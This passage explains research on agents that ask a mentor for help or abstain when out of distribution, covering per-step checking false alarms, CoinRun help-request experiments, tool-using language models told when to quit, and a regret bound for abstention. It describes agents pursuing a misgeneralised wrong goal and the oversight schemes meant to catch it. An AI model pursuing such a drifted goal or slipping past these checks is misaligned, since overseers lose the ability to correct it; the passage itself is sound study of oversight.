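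Checking at every step also causes false alarms. If the check has a 1% chance of wrongly stopping the robot at each step, independently of the other steps, it interrupts about 63% of 100-step trips. Checking only the original command avoids this but misses any later drift.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested a CoinRun agent that could ask an expert for an action. The agent asked whenever its highest action probability was unusually low, for example below the 20th percentile of the values seen in training. With that threshold, it would also ask on about a fifth of familiar steps. The agent always did better with help than alone, even when it rarely asked, but it tended to ask repeatedly only after it had already made a mistake.

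In the later CoinRun experiments that Plaut describes, the expert took over for the rest of the level. The two best methods were this probability threshold and deciding at random on each step whether to ask for help. Random requests worked because an agent that had missed the coin spent longer in the level and so had more chances to ask. Asking at random would be a poor strategy if the wrong goal were dangerous, since help might arrive too late. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for a harder version of the problem, in which the agent has to learn when to hand over control without meeting the expert during training.

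A language model that uses software tools can also stop a task. Plaut reports that, across 12 models and 144 tasks, instructions on when to quit raised average safety scores by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The experiment didn't test a prompt that mentioned safety without the option to quit, so some of the gain may come from the mention of safety.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, analyse an agent that cannot ask for help. On each input it can follow its trained policy or abstain for a reward of zero. They assume that the policy does well at the centre of its training data and that its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the reward at the centre is 1 and L is 2, following the policy is at least as good as abstaining within a distance of 0.5, but at a distance of 3 the reward could be as low as −5. Their algorithm tries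 the policy on inputs close enough to limit the loss and abstains on the rest. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, its average regret per decision falls towards zero, although the bound is useful only for inputs with few dimensions. They prove that no method can achieve this if every input is far from the training data, because the agent then has no input on which it can safely try the policy.

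An agent with a mentor can ask for help in unfamiliar states and learn from the answers. Plaut describes a proof that such an agent can come close to the mentor's performance while asking less and less often, even when some mistakes are irreparable. The proof requires the agent to measure exactly how similar a new state is to its past experience, which Plaut considers unrealistic.
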